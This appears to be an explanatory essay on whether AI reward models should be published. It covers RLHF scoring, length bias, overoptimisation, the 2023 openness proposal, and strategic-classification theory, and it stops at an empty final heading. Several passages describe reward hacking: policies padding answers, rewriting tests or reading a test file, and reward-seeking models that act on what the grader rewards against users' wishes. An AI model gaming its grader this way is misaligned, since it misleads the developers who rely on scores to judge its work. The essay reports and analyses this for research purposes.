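# Should reward models be published? Transparency and the risk of gaming

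## What a reward model is and what publishing one reveals

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system. During training, the system produces answers, the reward model gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one of the main stages that follow a language model's initial training on text.

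Some developers publish their reward models and others keep them private. Publication lets outsiders inspect, criticise and reuse the scoring, which was the core of a 2023 proposal to open these models up. It also gives a precise target to anyone who wants a high score. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on exactly what the developer publishes and who optimises against it.

### From comparisons to a score

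Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They train the reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r. Lambert gives the standard formula, which rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

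P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale. Answer A explains it in 60 words, and the reward model scores it 1.2. Answer B pads the same explanation to 200 words and scores 2.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a person would pick B over A is σ(1.0), or about 73%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap. A score of 2.2 on its own therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good.

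For each comparison in the data, the training loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose B, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose A, it is 1.31, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink or reverse the gap between the two scores. This simple objective still works at scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it to train eight reward models on 26 million pairs, and they released the models. Language models supplied many of the labels, working from human-verified examples, so the preferences in such a model may reflect human judgment only indirectly.

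Suppose that, among equally good answers, people pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model fits that data best if it scores the longer answer about 0.4 higher, since σ(0.4) is roughly 0.6. A model trained this way can favour length even though nobody wrote a rule in favour of it. A feature like length here, which raises the score without improving the answer, is a quirk.

### From a score to a policy

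The model that developers train or select to score well is the policy. During training it writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. A penalty, with strength β, discourages the policy from drifting far from its starting point. The ideal end point of this process has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Bias Substitution*:

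new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

If β = 0.1 and the starting policy writes the long and short answers equally often, a score advantage of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the long answer by e^4, about 55. The trained policy then writes the long answer 98% of the time, although people preferred it only 60% of the time. Real training runs stop short of this ideal end point, but they move towards it. Best-of-N sampling has the same effect without any training. A developer draws N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so among equally good answers the longest is always chosen.

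In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. On a question-answering dataset called WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) during training. When they compared only answers of similar length, the rise in scores accounted for just 2% of the total gain. The share was 27% and 53% on two other datasets, so length mattered less there. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The judges in those comparisons were language models, which may have their own length bias, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

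A reward function is any rule that scores an output or action for training or ranking. A reward model is one kind, and a program that checks a final answer against a key is another. The grader is whatever does the scoring in a given task, whether that is a reward model, a test suite, a scoring script or a judging language model.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by means the designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), places padding at the mild end of a scale and policies that rewrite the tests meant to check their work at the severe end. Overoptimisation begins when further optimisation keeps raising the score but lowers real quality. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report such a fall in one policy, whose quality rating, as estimated by a larger reference judge,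 peaked at 803 and dropped to 501 by the end of the run.

### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish a policy's weights and withhold the reward model used to train it, as Meta did with Llama 2, according to *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes levels of access for AI models in general, from a hosted app to free release of weights, data and code. Reward models need their own set of levels, partly because a developer can also publish a list of their faults.

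The most limited form of openness is a written description of the reward model, such as the rubric that annotators followed or the formula that combines the scores. For a hand-written grader, the description can be complete. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward that is part neural and part hand-written. The neural part is a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before giving each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. In training, the policy's output grew rapidly longer, mostly in its private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. NVIDIA therefore added a hand-written term that favours the shorter outputs in each group of sixteen, which cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy. Because NVIDIA published the formula and its coefficients, a reader can work out that the basic term separates the longest and shortest outputs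 by up to one point, on top of a base score that runs from about 1 to 5. A reader cannot do the same for the neural part, because a rubric records what the designers wanted and would not include any unintended bonus for padding.

The training data reveal more. NVIDIA published its human comparisons under an open licence in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), and comparable public datasets go back to 2022. An outsider with the data can count how often the longer answer won, trace a quirk to its source, or train an imitation of the reward model. But these counts are an imperfect guide to how the reward model scores answers. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the preferred answers were only slightly longer on the whole, yet on WebGPT the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Rebalancing the WebGPT pairs by length removed the correlation but reduced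 the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On a dataset of conversations, the same rebalancing barely changed the correlation.

With query access, outsiders can get scores from the reward model without seeing inside it. A researcher, or anyone else, can pad a correct answer, resubmit it and see whether the score goes up. Query access is also enough to train a policy, because reinforcement learning needs only the scores, but training takes many queries. At each training step, NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano uses 128 prompts with sixteen answers each and compares every answer with its neighbour, which comes to 2,048 judgements. A company that hosts a reward model could notice that volume and cap it, but it would struggle to notice someone using thirty queries to polish a single text.

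Publishing a reward model's full weights gives outsiders white-box access. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), this access lets auditors of any AI system run attacks that follow the gradient (the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest), study internal activations, and fine-tune the model. An attacker can use the same methods, and the owner can no longer cap queries or withdraw the model. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the full reward model it had used for RLHF, along with training data and recipes.

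Weights also let outsiders test a reward model in the role it was built for, training a policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before their verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the judges that answered at once trained the better policy, as rated by the reference judge. An outsider who could only check accuracy on a fixed set would probably have chosen the worse judge for training.

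A list of a reward model's known quirks is the easiest thing to publish and to use, since using it doesn't require a graphics card. A developer who reads that the model overvalues length can correct for it, but a writer can use the same information to raise their score by padding their text.

### Routes from publication to gaming

Publishing a reward model can lead to gaming when developers train policies against it, when people write content to suit it, or when AI models learn about it.

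Developers can train against a published reward model without bad intent. NVIDIA used the Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model for RLHF on a later model of its own, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). Such reuse is much of the point of publishing, but it exposes every policy trained on the same grader to the same quirks. Lamparth and colleagues show how even a careful developer can go wrong. They trained a small Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for length. Answers got shorter as intended, but the policy also stated them with more confidence and got more of them wrong on open-ended factual questions, although its multiple-choice accuracy held. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had not changed.

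Keeping a reward model private does not remove the risk of gaming, because the developer's own policy trains against the model and can exploit its flaws just as well. Publication exposes more policies to the same flaws, and releasing the weights also makes the search for those flaws more efficient. The most direct evidence on this comes from experiments that optimise against open reward models.

People who write for the score, by contrast, act on purpose and usually have one text to improve. They can game a reward model wherever it ranks or filters text. Some developers, for example, use reward models to choose training data, so an author who wanted a text included could adapt it to the filter. Search engine optimisation is the familiar precedent. Hearsay about what reward models favour may not be enough for this. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five published reward models in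 *One Bias After Another* and found that an older one favoured verbose answers while several newer ones penalised them. An author who had only heard that reward models favour length would pad the text and lose points with those newer models. Publishing the particular model, or its quirks, removes that uncertainty. The main evidence on this kind of gaming comes from theory about hidden scoring rules and the history of rules in public use, because both deal with people who respond to a rule on purpose.

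An AI model can also learn about its grader without being trained against it. The information may be in the task itself, as when a coding agent finds the test file that will check its work, or in training data, which can include papers and forum posts about what reward models favour. Wang and colleagues argue that training on small shortcuts can teach a model to represent the evaluator as something separate from the task. A model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers, is reward-seeking. For this kind of learning, a plain-language list of quirks is probably more dangerous than the weights, because text about a grader can easily end up in a training corpus, whereas a language model learns nothing from a file of several billion numbers in its corpus. Two groups of experiments test this, one by varying whether a model can see its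 grader and the other by training models on text about what is rewarded.

The same openness lets auditors find a quirk before anyone exploits it. To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and prepared a short correct answer to each, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer stretched to about 480 words. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. The newer models penalized verbosity so strongly that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for the old length quirk. Using the weights, they found and removed a direction in each model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones, which narrowed the gap between the two versions without reducing accuracy. *Reward Models Inherit Value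 Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used similar access to study ten open reward models from several developers.

Audits of published models give direct evidence on whether publishing helps in this way, and tests of remedies show whether finding a quirk leads to fixing it. The Llama experiment is a reason for caution about the fix. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set can distinguish a quirk that is gone from one that has moved to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The auditor has to optimise against the repaired reward model and examine the output, which requires the weights or many queries. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing such quirks, and none reported results from this kind of test.

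## The 2023 proposal to publish reward models and the objections to it

On 2 January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT came out, a user called elandgre posted *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. elandgre claimed that publishing reward models is essential for building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that companies can publish them and still compete.

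*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) pointed out that finished chatbots faced heavy scrutiny, including public contests to break them. But developers had historically neither released nor rigorously evaluated the reward models behind those chatbots.

### Making alignment cheaper

The proposal rests on a distinction between capabilities and alignment. On this view, a language model gets its abilities from scale, and alignment tunes the model to use those abilities in ways people prefer. The world becomes safer if alignment advances faster relative to capabilities, so it helps to reduce "alignment taxes". The proposal uses researcher Jan Leike's list of three such taxes: lost performance, the money and effort of development, and the delay before release.

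One argument for publishing reward models is that anyone who downloads one avoids the cost of building their own and can start reinforcement learning sooner. The company that publishes the model would benefit too, because outsiders would contribute ratings, much as programmers contribute to open-source software such as PyTorch.

Borrowing a published reward model does reduce costs, but the author overstates the saving in claiming that the cost of building a reward model falls to zero. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between reward models and human raters at roughly 60 to 75%, so a borrowed model's judgments will differ from those of human raters on at least about a quarter of comparisons. The borrower still has to find out how their own policy exploits those errors, and the Llama experiment showed that even a careful borrower can fail to do so.

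Outside contributions depend more on the data than on the model, because a new rating has to go into a dataset and someone then has to retrain the model on it. That person must also decide which ratings to accept, since contributors could submit ones that favour their own products or politics. A company that published only the weights would get bug reports, but few of the ratings that the proposal was meant to attract.

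Those ratings matter most for the argument about performance. The author noticed that ChatGPT miscounted syllables in haiku and guessed that few poets had checked its training data. Harder subjects would need rarer expertise. The author could not give a useful rating to Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and neither could a reward model trained on the author's ratings. The author argued that only an open project could gather enough experts. Developers have since increased the number of ratings by having language models supply many of the labels, as Skywork did. This produces far more data than volunteers could, but the labels don't obviously reflect the judgement of a poet or a mathematician, so this part of the argument still has some force.

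More speculatively, the author suggested that alignment improves performance instead of reducing it, noting that human raters had preferred models tuned to follow instructions over models 100 times their size, and that the public had taken to ChatGPT faster than to any earlier model. But this kind of training optimises for raters' preferences, so their approval is weak evidence that a model has become more truthful or safer. The suggestion also weakens the case for publication. If alignment improves performance, a rich company will do it anyway, and a free reward model mainly helps developers who can't afford to build their own.

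### Letting outsiders inspect the scoring

The author also wanted as many people as possible to study how reward functions break "while the stakes are still relatively low". Lambert and colleagues argue that this matters especially for reward models. Anyone can attack a closed chatbot through its interface, but nobody outside the company can access its private reward model, which the company may reuse to train the next chatbot. A flaw in the reward model could therefore outlast the chatbot in which users first noticed its effects.

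They propose two tests. An auditor could compare the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones, or search for strings that get unexpectedly high or low scores, because a policy might find the same strings during training. Both tests need only query access. Lambert asked for roughly that in the spring of 2023 in *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models, and cited the LessWrong post as making the same case from the standpoint of alignment.

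Some research requires access to a model's weights. One commenter on the LessWrong post hoped that people would study the internals of language models that CarperAI, an open-source group, planned to train with RLHF and release. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* later examined the internals of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, identifying features that strongly affect its score and using some of them to manipulate it.

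The author's last argument for openness was political. Language models already showed political bias, and some refused to argue in favour of fossil fuels. The author wrote that the values governing the future "should be visible to all", and that the public should choose them. Publishing a reward model would make its values more visible. A critic could submit equally well-written essays for and against fossil fuels and compare the scores. This would reveal more about the reward model's bias than a chatbot's refusal, which might come from another part of the system.

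But outsiders can't tell from the scores where a preference came from. Lambert expected companies to move from asking people what they prefer to watching what they do, such as whether they close the tab halfway through an answer or request another. A reward model trained on those signals might favour answers that keep people in the conversation, and an outsider with the weights could detect this without learning that the company had aimed for it.

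Letting the public see a reward model is also far from letting them choose what it rewards. The author had ChatGPT write the post's conclusion, then added a note saying they would mark the text down slightly if the reward model were open, because it left out the public's role in shaping reward models and credited the author with an argument they never made. It is easy to imagine one person making such a correction, but much harder to say how a company should combine corrections from millions of people who disagree, and publishing the reward model does not settle that.

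### Whether publication spreads dangerous abilities

The author anticipated the objection that open release puts powerful technology in the wrong hands. They agreed that some things, such as nuclear weapons, should stay closed, and were unsure about publishing the largest language models. Reward models seemed much safer to them, because most of a language model's abilities come from its initial training on text and publishing a reward model would add little to those abilities.

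A company can share a reward model's scores without giving away the language model it was built from, but publishing the weights can reveal it. Lambert and colleagues note that a reward model adapted from a language model can still generate text. A company that builds its reward model from its best unreleased language model would therefore give away much of that language model by publishing the weights. It can avoid this by offering query access instead, or by building on a language model that is already public.

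The wider debate about open AI models involves the same trade-off. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, weighs outside oversight and faster progress against a growing potential for misuse. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, a November 2023 blog post, supports openness, provided that open models stay well behind those of the leading companies. By that standard, it is easy to defend publishing a reward model built on an older or public language model, but not one built on a company's newest system.

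### The objections in the comments

Two of the five comments on the LessWrong post raised the problem of gaming. One commenter predicted that people would overoptimise published reward models and that the resulting backlash might outweigh the benefits. The commenter suggested publishing the trained policies instead.

The author took this to mean that less competent organisations would overfit to the reward model and produce worse systems than OpenAI or Anthropic could. They called the objection fair, but saw it as a reason to publish the policy as well as the reward model. They also guessed that a completely unaligned model would provoke more backlash than an imperfectly aligned one. Neither side had evidence about how the public would react.

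Overoptimisation can happen even when a reward model is unpublished. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in August 2024 that developers can't run RLHF for long because the policy "quickly learns to respond in ways that game the reward model". Publication changes who decides when to stop. In the earlier example, a penalty strength (β) of 0.1 produced long answers 98% of the time. A β of 1 would produce them 60% of the time, matching the human preference, but a careless borrower who set β at 0.05 would get them 99.97% of the time. The publisher can recommend a setting but can't enforce it.

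Publishing only the policy would avoid this but lose most of the benefits. Outsiders could see how the policy behaves but could not test the scoring that produced the behaviour, and other developers would still have to build their own reward models. The commenter's proposal makes most sense for someone who cares more about the public having good AI systems than about inspection.

Another comment compared the problem to search engine optimisation. People who want a language model to repeat their ideas could learn which wording the reward model scores highly, then use it in dishonest text. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores answers written by the policy, not outsiders' articles, so this risk arises only if a company also uses the reward model to filter or rank outside text. A company that used a different reward model for filtering could publish the one it used for training without showing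 writers how to pass the filter.

The last comment accepted that an open reward function invites this kind of gaming, and suggested an open "training" reward and a hidden "test" reward. Anthropic had already done something similar internally. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, it split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, trained the policy against one of them and scored the policy with both. It did this to measure overoptimisation, not to keep a reward model secret.

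A second reward model of this kind catches only the errors that the two models don't share. If raters in both halves of the data prefer longer answers, both models will learn to reward length, and the test score will rise along with the training score as the answers get longer. To catch shared errors, the hidden grader needs different data, different raters or a different method. Hiding it also limits the political argument for openness, because the public can't examine the values in a grader that may decide which policy the company releases.

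### The competitive objection

The author thought that companies kept reward models private mainly to protect their competitive position, and that this was a mistake because open datasets would eventually beat anything one company could build. The author also argued that publishing the reward model would not turn large language models into a commodity, since few companies have the computing power and technical experience to train them. Better alignment would also enlarge the market so much that companies would lose little by sharing it with a few rivals.

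Lambert was less sure of the companies' motives. He wondered whether they had assumed that nobody would use the access, or whether they feared that it would make their products very easy to copy. The fear has some basis, since a rival with unlimited queries could train its own policy on judgements that someone else had paid for. A small query allowance for researchers would be much less useful to a rival, because training takes many queries. Lambert also argued that reward models seemed to pose less risk to intellectual property than the language models themselves, whose outputs people were already using to train competing systems.

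The proposal's argument also shows why a company might hesitate to publish. The more a published reward model saves other developers, the more it helps the publisher's rivals. The publisher recoups this only if outsiders return useful data or improvements, which it cannot make them do.

Companies' later decisions are consistent with such a calculation, though they don't prove it. Meta published Llama 2's policy but evidently saw some reason to withhold the reward model. NVIDIA has published several reward models. It mainly sells the chips on which other companies train their models, so it gains when more developers adopt RLHF.

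### What developers have published since

Many more reward models have become public since 2023. NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B Reward in June 2024 under its own open model licence, which permits commercial use. That September, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model for mathematics. In 2025, Skywork released the eight models described earlier. NVIDIA's 2026 release of the reward model behind Nemotron 3 Ultra came closest to the original proposal, because NVIDIA had used that model to train its own policy.

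These releases achieve much of the cost saving the author hoped for. Small teams can now download a reward model, and researchers can compare ten of them in a single study. The releases do less to show the public the values in the AI systems people use, which the author also wanted, because an audit of Skywork's models reveals little about the reward models used to train ChatGPT or Claude.

Instead of reward models, OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which describe how each company wants its models to behave. Readers can criticise the aims in these documents, but can't use them to check whether training rewarded something else.

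### Documenting the reward instead of releasing it

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) had proposed a more demanding kind of document before the LessWrong post appeared. Their white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, called for developers to record what a system optimises for and why. A Reward Report would list the kinds of feedback developers used, the performance measures they considered and their reasons for the final choice. It would also say what would lead them to revise the report. Gilbert and colleagues wanted these reports to form part of outside oversight in safety-critical areas, so that third parties could audit design choices and people could challenge them in court.

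Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 as the main example. They argued that the objective needs its own record because the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether the designers optimise for arrival time or for fuel. They also wanted developers to keep updating the report, because a system can change after release as its developers retrain it on users' behaviour. An ordinary model card describes a model at one moment and would miss those changes.

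Lambert later presented Reward Reports as a partial substitute for openness. In Interconnects' *The RLHF battle lines are drawn*, he argued that withholding models is itself harmful because outsiders can't trace the values a company has built in. He said companies that won't release their models should at least disclose how they try to reduce harm.

A Reward Report could supply what the weights leave out, such as whether the company trained on ratings or on clicks. It would also be of little help to a rival, who can't train a policy on a description. But outsiders must trust the company to describe the scoring accurately, and the company itself may not know about an unintended quirk. The risk of gaming rises as the reports get more useful. A writer learns almost nothing new from a statement that a company rewards accuracy and brevity, but an update that names a quirk carries the same risk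 as any published list of quirks.

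## What theory says about hiding a scoring rule

Careless labelling is only one source of quirks. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can safely optimise a stand-in for what it really wants. They call the stand-in the proxy and the real aim the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. It is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

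J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point only for cleaning the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy leaves out the kitchen but is safe, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms.

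This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the kitchen, every day, and earns nothing from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. Another policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and earns 0.5 from both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and halves the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that can randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if the developer considers only policies that score close to the maximum. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. A language model picks each word with some probability, and training adjusts those probabilities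 continuously, so the result for randomised policies applies to it.

Under this definition, one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem gives reason to expect exploitable flaws in any reward model, but it doesn't show how severe they will be. It also holds whether or not outsiders can see the model. The argument for secrecy therefore has to be that hiding a flawed rule changes how people respond to it.

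### A bar that applicants can see

Strategic classification is the study of how people deliberately respond to a decision rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the standard game. A decision-maker, such as a bank, commits to a rule and announces it. Each applicant then decides whether passing is worth the effort and expense of changing their features. The bank sees only the resulting features and applies its rule to them. Because it knows how much effort and expense each change takes, it can predict the responses and choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has adapted. In the basic version, every change is gaming. For example, opening another credit card may raise an applicant's score, but it doesn't make them more likely to repay.

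Suppose a bank's applicants are qualified if their true score is 50 or more, and each can raise their score by up to 10 points. If the bank published a bar of 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more would pass, so it publishes a bar of 60. Applicants between 50 and 60 raise their scores to 60 and pass, and nobody below 50 can reach it. The bank makes no mistakes, but many qualified applicants have to spend effort to look better than they are.

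Now suppose the bank keeps the bar of 60 secret and applicants believe it is 59. Those between 49 and 59 raise their scores to 59. Those between 59 and 60 think they have already passed and do nothing. Both groups fail, so the bank rejects every qualified applicant below 60. If applicants believe the bar is 61, those between 51 and 61 raise their scores to 61 and pass. The only qualified applicants who fail are those between 50 and 51, who think the bar is out of reach and don't try.

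### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when the decision-maker hides a rule minus the error rate when it publishes the same rule. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, hiding the rule raises the error rate by 10 percentage points when applicants believe the bar is 59 and by 1 point when they believe it is 61.

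In both cases applicants misjudge the bar by one point, so their version of the rule differs from the real one on only 1% of scores. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome changes because of this error the enlargement set. The set can be far larger than the share of scores affected, because gaming gathers applicants at the bar, where a small misjudgement decides the outcome. In the example, it is everyone from 50 to 60 when applicants guess low and everyone from 50 to 51 when they guess high.

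Ghalme and colleagues prove that everybody in the enlargement set would pass under the published rule but fails under the secret one. Secrecy therefore hurts the decision-maker if most of these people are qualified and helps if most are not. They also show that secrecy always increases the decision-maker's error rate when the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error rate. For example, if the published rule misjudges 3% of applicants and the enlargement set contains 10%, secrecy can correct at most 3% and must misjudge at least 7% who would have been judged correctly.

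A bank that set its bar at 50 without allowing for gaming misjudges fewer applicants if it hides its rule. The table gives the percentage of applicants that each bank misjudges.

| Real bar | Published | Secret, applicants guess one point low | Secret, applicants guess one point high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (allows for gaming) | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 (ignores gaming) | 10 | 0 | 9 |

If the bar is 50 and applicants guess 49, the unqualified ones stop just short and the qualified ones pass without doing anything. A reward model fitted to answers that nobody wrote to score well on it is closer to this second bank, because its designers left no margin for gaming. The argument that secrecy backfires is strongest for rules that already account for how people will respond to them.

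A bank that knew its applicants always guessed one point low could deliberately choose a secret bar of 50. Ghalme and colleagues show that a decision-maker with this kind of knowledge can learn a good secret rule, but they consider the situation unrealistic. Hiding the rule usually also makes it harder for a firm to predict how people will respond.

Ghalme and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by hiding the rule, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The task was to predict which of two classes Prosper's own risk rating fell into, based on six features that applicants could change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. They simulated the gaming and used a classifier designed to withstand it. When the simulated applicants knew the rule, the classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary one on data that nobody had gamed (84%).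 When the rule was hidden, each applicant estimated it from a sample of past decisions. Accuracy was then about 9 percentage points lower with small samples, and still about 4 points lower when each applicant had 4,096 examples. Even with 1,024 examples, many applicants changed their features in the right direction but not far enough to reach the classifier's threshold.

The experiment probably overstates the harm from hiding the rule when applicants are cautious. Its applicants aimed exactly at their estimate of the bar, but someone unsure of the bar might aim higher, and guessing high does little damage in the worked example. The experiment also measures agreement with Prosper's rating, not whether borrowers repaid.

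Secrecy also hurt some applicants more than others. Roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed a published rule failed when they had seen only a few past decisions. In a second analysis, applicants learned about the rule from their contacts in Prosper's social network. One applicant would have received a loan if she had reported her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused too. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) extends this work to gaps between groups that start with different beliefs about the rule.

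### Publishing part of the rule

A decision-maker can also publish part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this as a truthful hint, which is a set of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, a lender might announce that it ignores collateral. Applicants discard the possibilities that the hint excludes, then make the change with the best expected payoff.

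Suppose the bar is 55, qualified applicants still start at 50, and each extra point costs an applicant 10% of what the loan is worth to them. If the bank publishes the bar, unqualified applicants between 45 and 50 raise their scores to 55 and pass. If the bank keeps the bar secret, and applicants think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, nobody raises their score, because each point adds only 2.5 percentage points to the chance of passing. Qualified applicants between 50 and 55 then fail. But if the bank truthfully announces that the bar is between 52 and 60, each point in that range adds 12.5 percentage points. Applicants between 50 and 60 then raise their scores to 60, and the bank makes no mistakes, because for anyone below 50 reaching 60 would cost more than the loan is worth.

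This example uses a formula that Cohen and colleagues derive for evenly spread beliefs. The bank could have done equally well by publishing a bar of 60. A hint is most useful to a decision-maker that can't move its bar far enough.

Their own example has such a limit, since scores run only from 0 to 2. Applicants need 1.9 to be qualified, and each can raise their score by up to a point. The best published bar is 2, which classifies only 55% of applicants correctly. Accuracy rises to 100% if the bar stays at 2 but applicants know only that it is either 1.8 or 2 and think 1.8 is nine times as likely. Unqualified applicants then raise their scores only to 1.8, while qualified ones, who already score above 1.8, find the small step to 2 worth taking. But the applicants held those beliefs before the bank released anything, so the bank would have done equally well by releasing nothing. The gain comes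 from their misplaced confidence in 1.8, which might not last through many rounds of rejections.

Cohen and colleagues also distinguish wrongful rejections from wrongful acceptances. Publishing the whole rule minimizes wrongful rejections, as long as the passing threshold is no lower than the true standard. Revealing nothing about the rule never lets through more unqualified applicants than publishing it in full. In a reward model, a padded answer with a high score is like an unqualified applicant who passes. These results give some support for secrecy if the main worry is gaming, and a reason to publish if the worry is that good answers will score badly.

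Cohen and colleagues prove that choosing the best hint is computationally intractable (NP-hard) when applicants can hold any beliefs about the rule, though they give a fast method for the case where applicants consider every candidate rule equally likely. Podimata notes that researchers have not settled on a standard model of what people know about a hidden rule, and the results above depend heavily on which model is used.

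### Rules that change over time

Many decision-makers revise their rules as they see more cases. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that meets applicants one at a time and can change its rule after each. If it hides the current rule, applicants respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as students go by earlier years' admission cutoffs. Each past rule gets γ times the weight of the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a γ close to 1 means a long memory.

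Shao and colleagues compare mistake bounds, meaning the most mistakes that the best method can make on any sequence of applicants. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, they show that hiding the rule multiplies the bound by at most

k_in / (1 − γ)

where k_in is the largest number of different starting profiles that applicants can make look the same. If five profiles can end up looking alike and γ is 0.9, the bound could be as much as 50 times higher. They also prove that each of the two factors is unavoidable in some situations.

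The factor k_in arises because the decision-maker learns less from a rejection when the rule is hidden. Under a published rule, an applicant who can't pass has no reason to change anything, so a rejected applicant's features are genuine. Under a hidden rule, a rejected applicant may have changed their features without success, and the decision-maker can't tell which of the k_in profiles they started with. Shao and colleagues find the same factor under a published rule if applicants with no chance of passing may change their features anyway.

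These worst-case results apply to methods that don't randomise, and they assume that some rule in the decision-maker's set would make no mistakes. They don't show how much a typical decision-maker would lose by keeping its rule secret.

In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) ask whether a decision-maker gains by choosing its rule at random. An imagined adversary picks each applicant to cause as many mistakes as possible, knowing the probability of each rule but not which one is drawn. In one version of the game, the applicant also knows only the probabilities. In the other, the decision-maker draws the rule first and shows it to the applicant, who then adapts.

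Regret is the number of mistakes beyond those that the best single rule would have made. When the decision-maker picks a rule at random and hides which one it picked, regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, T. When it reveals the rule, regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), provided the adversary fixes the sequence of applicants in advance. Ignoring constants, that is 100 extra mistakes in the first 1,000 cases and 10,000 in a million, so the rate falls from 10% to 1%. To achieve this, the decision-maker occasionally announces that it will accept everyone, so applicants have no reason to disguise themselves and it sees their true features.

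Ahmadi and colleagues explain that the applicant and the decision-maker are not complete opponents. An applicant who knows the rule responds predictably, so the decision-maker can plan for the response. The random draw is useful because the adversary can't predict it, and this remains true when the applicant sees the draw.

### Whether secrecy makes people work harder

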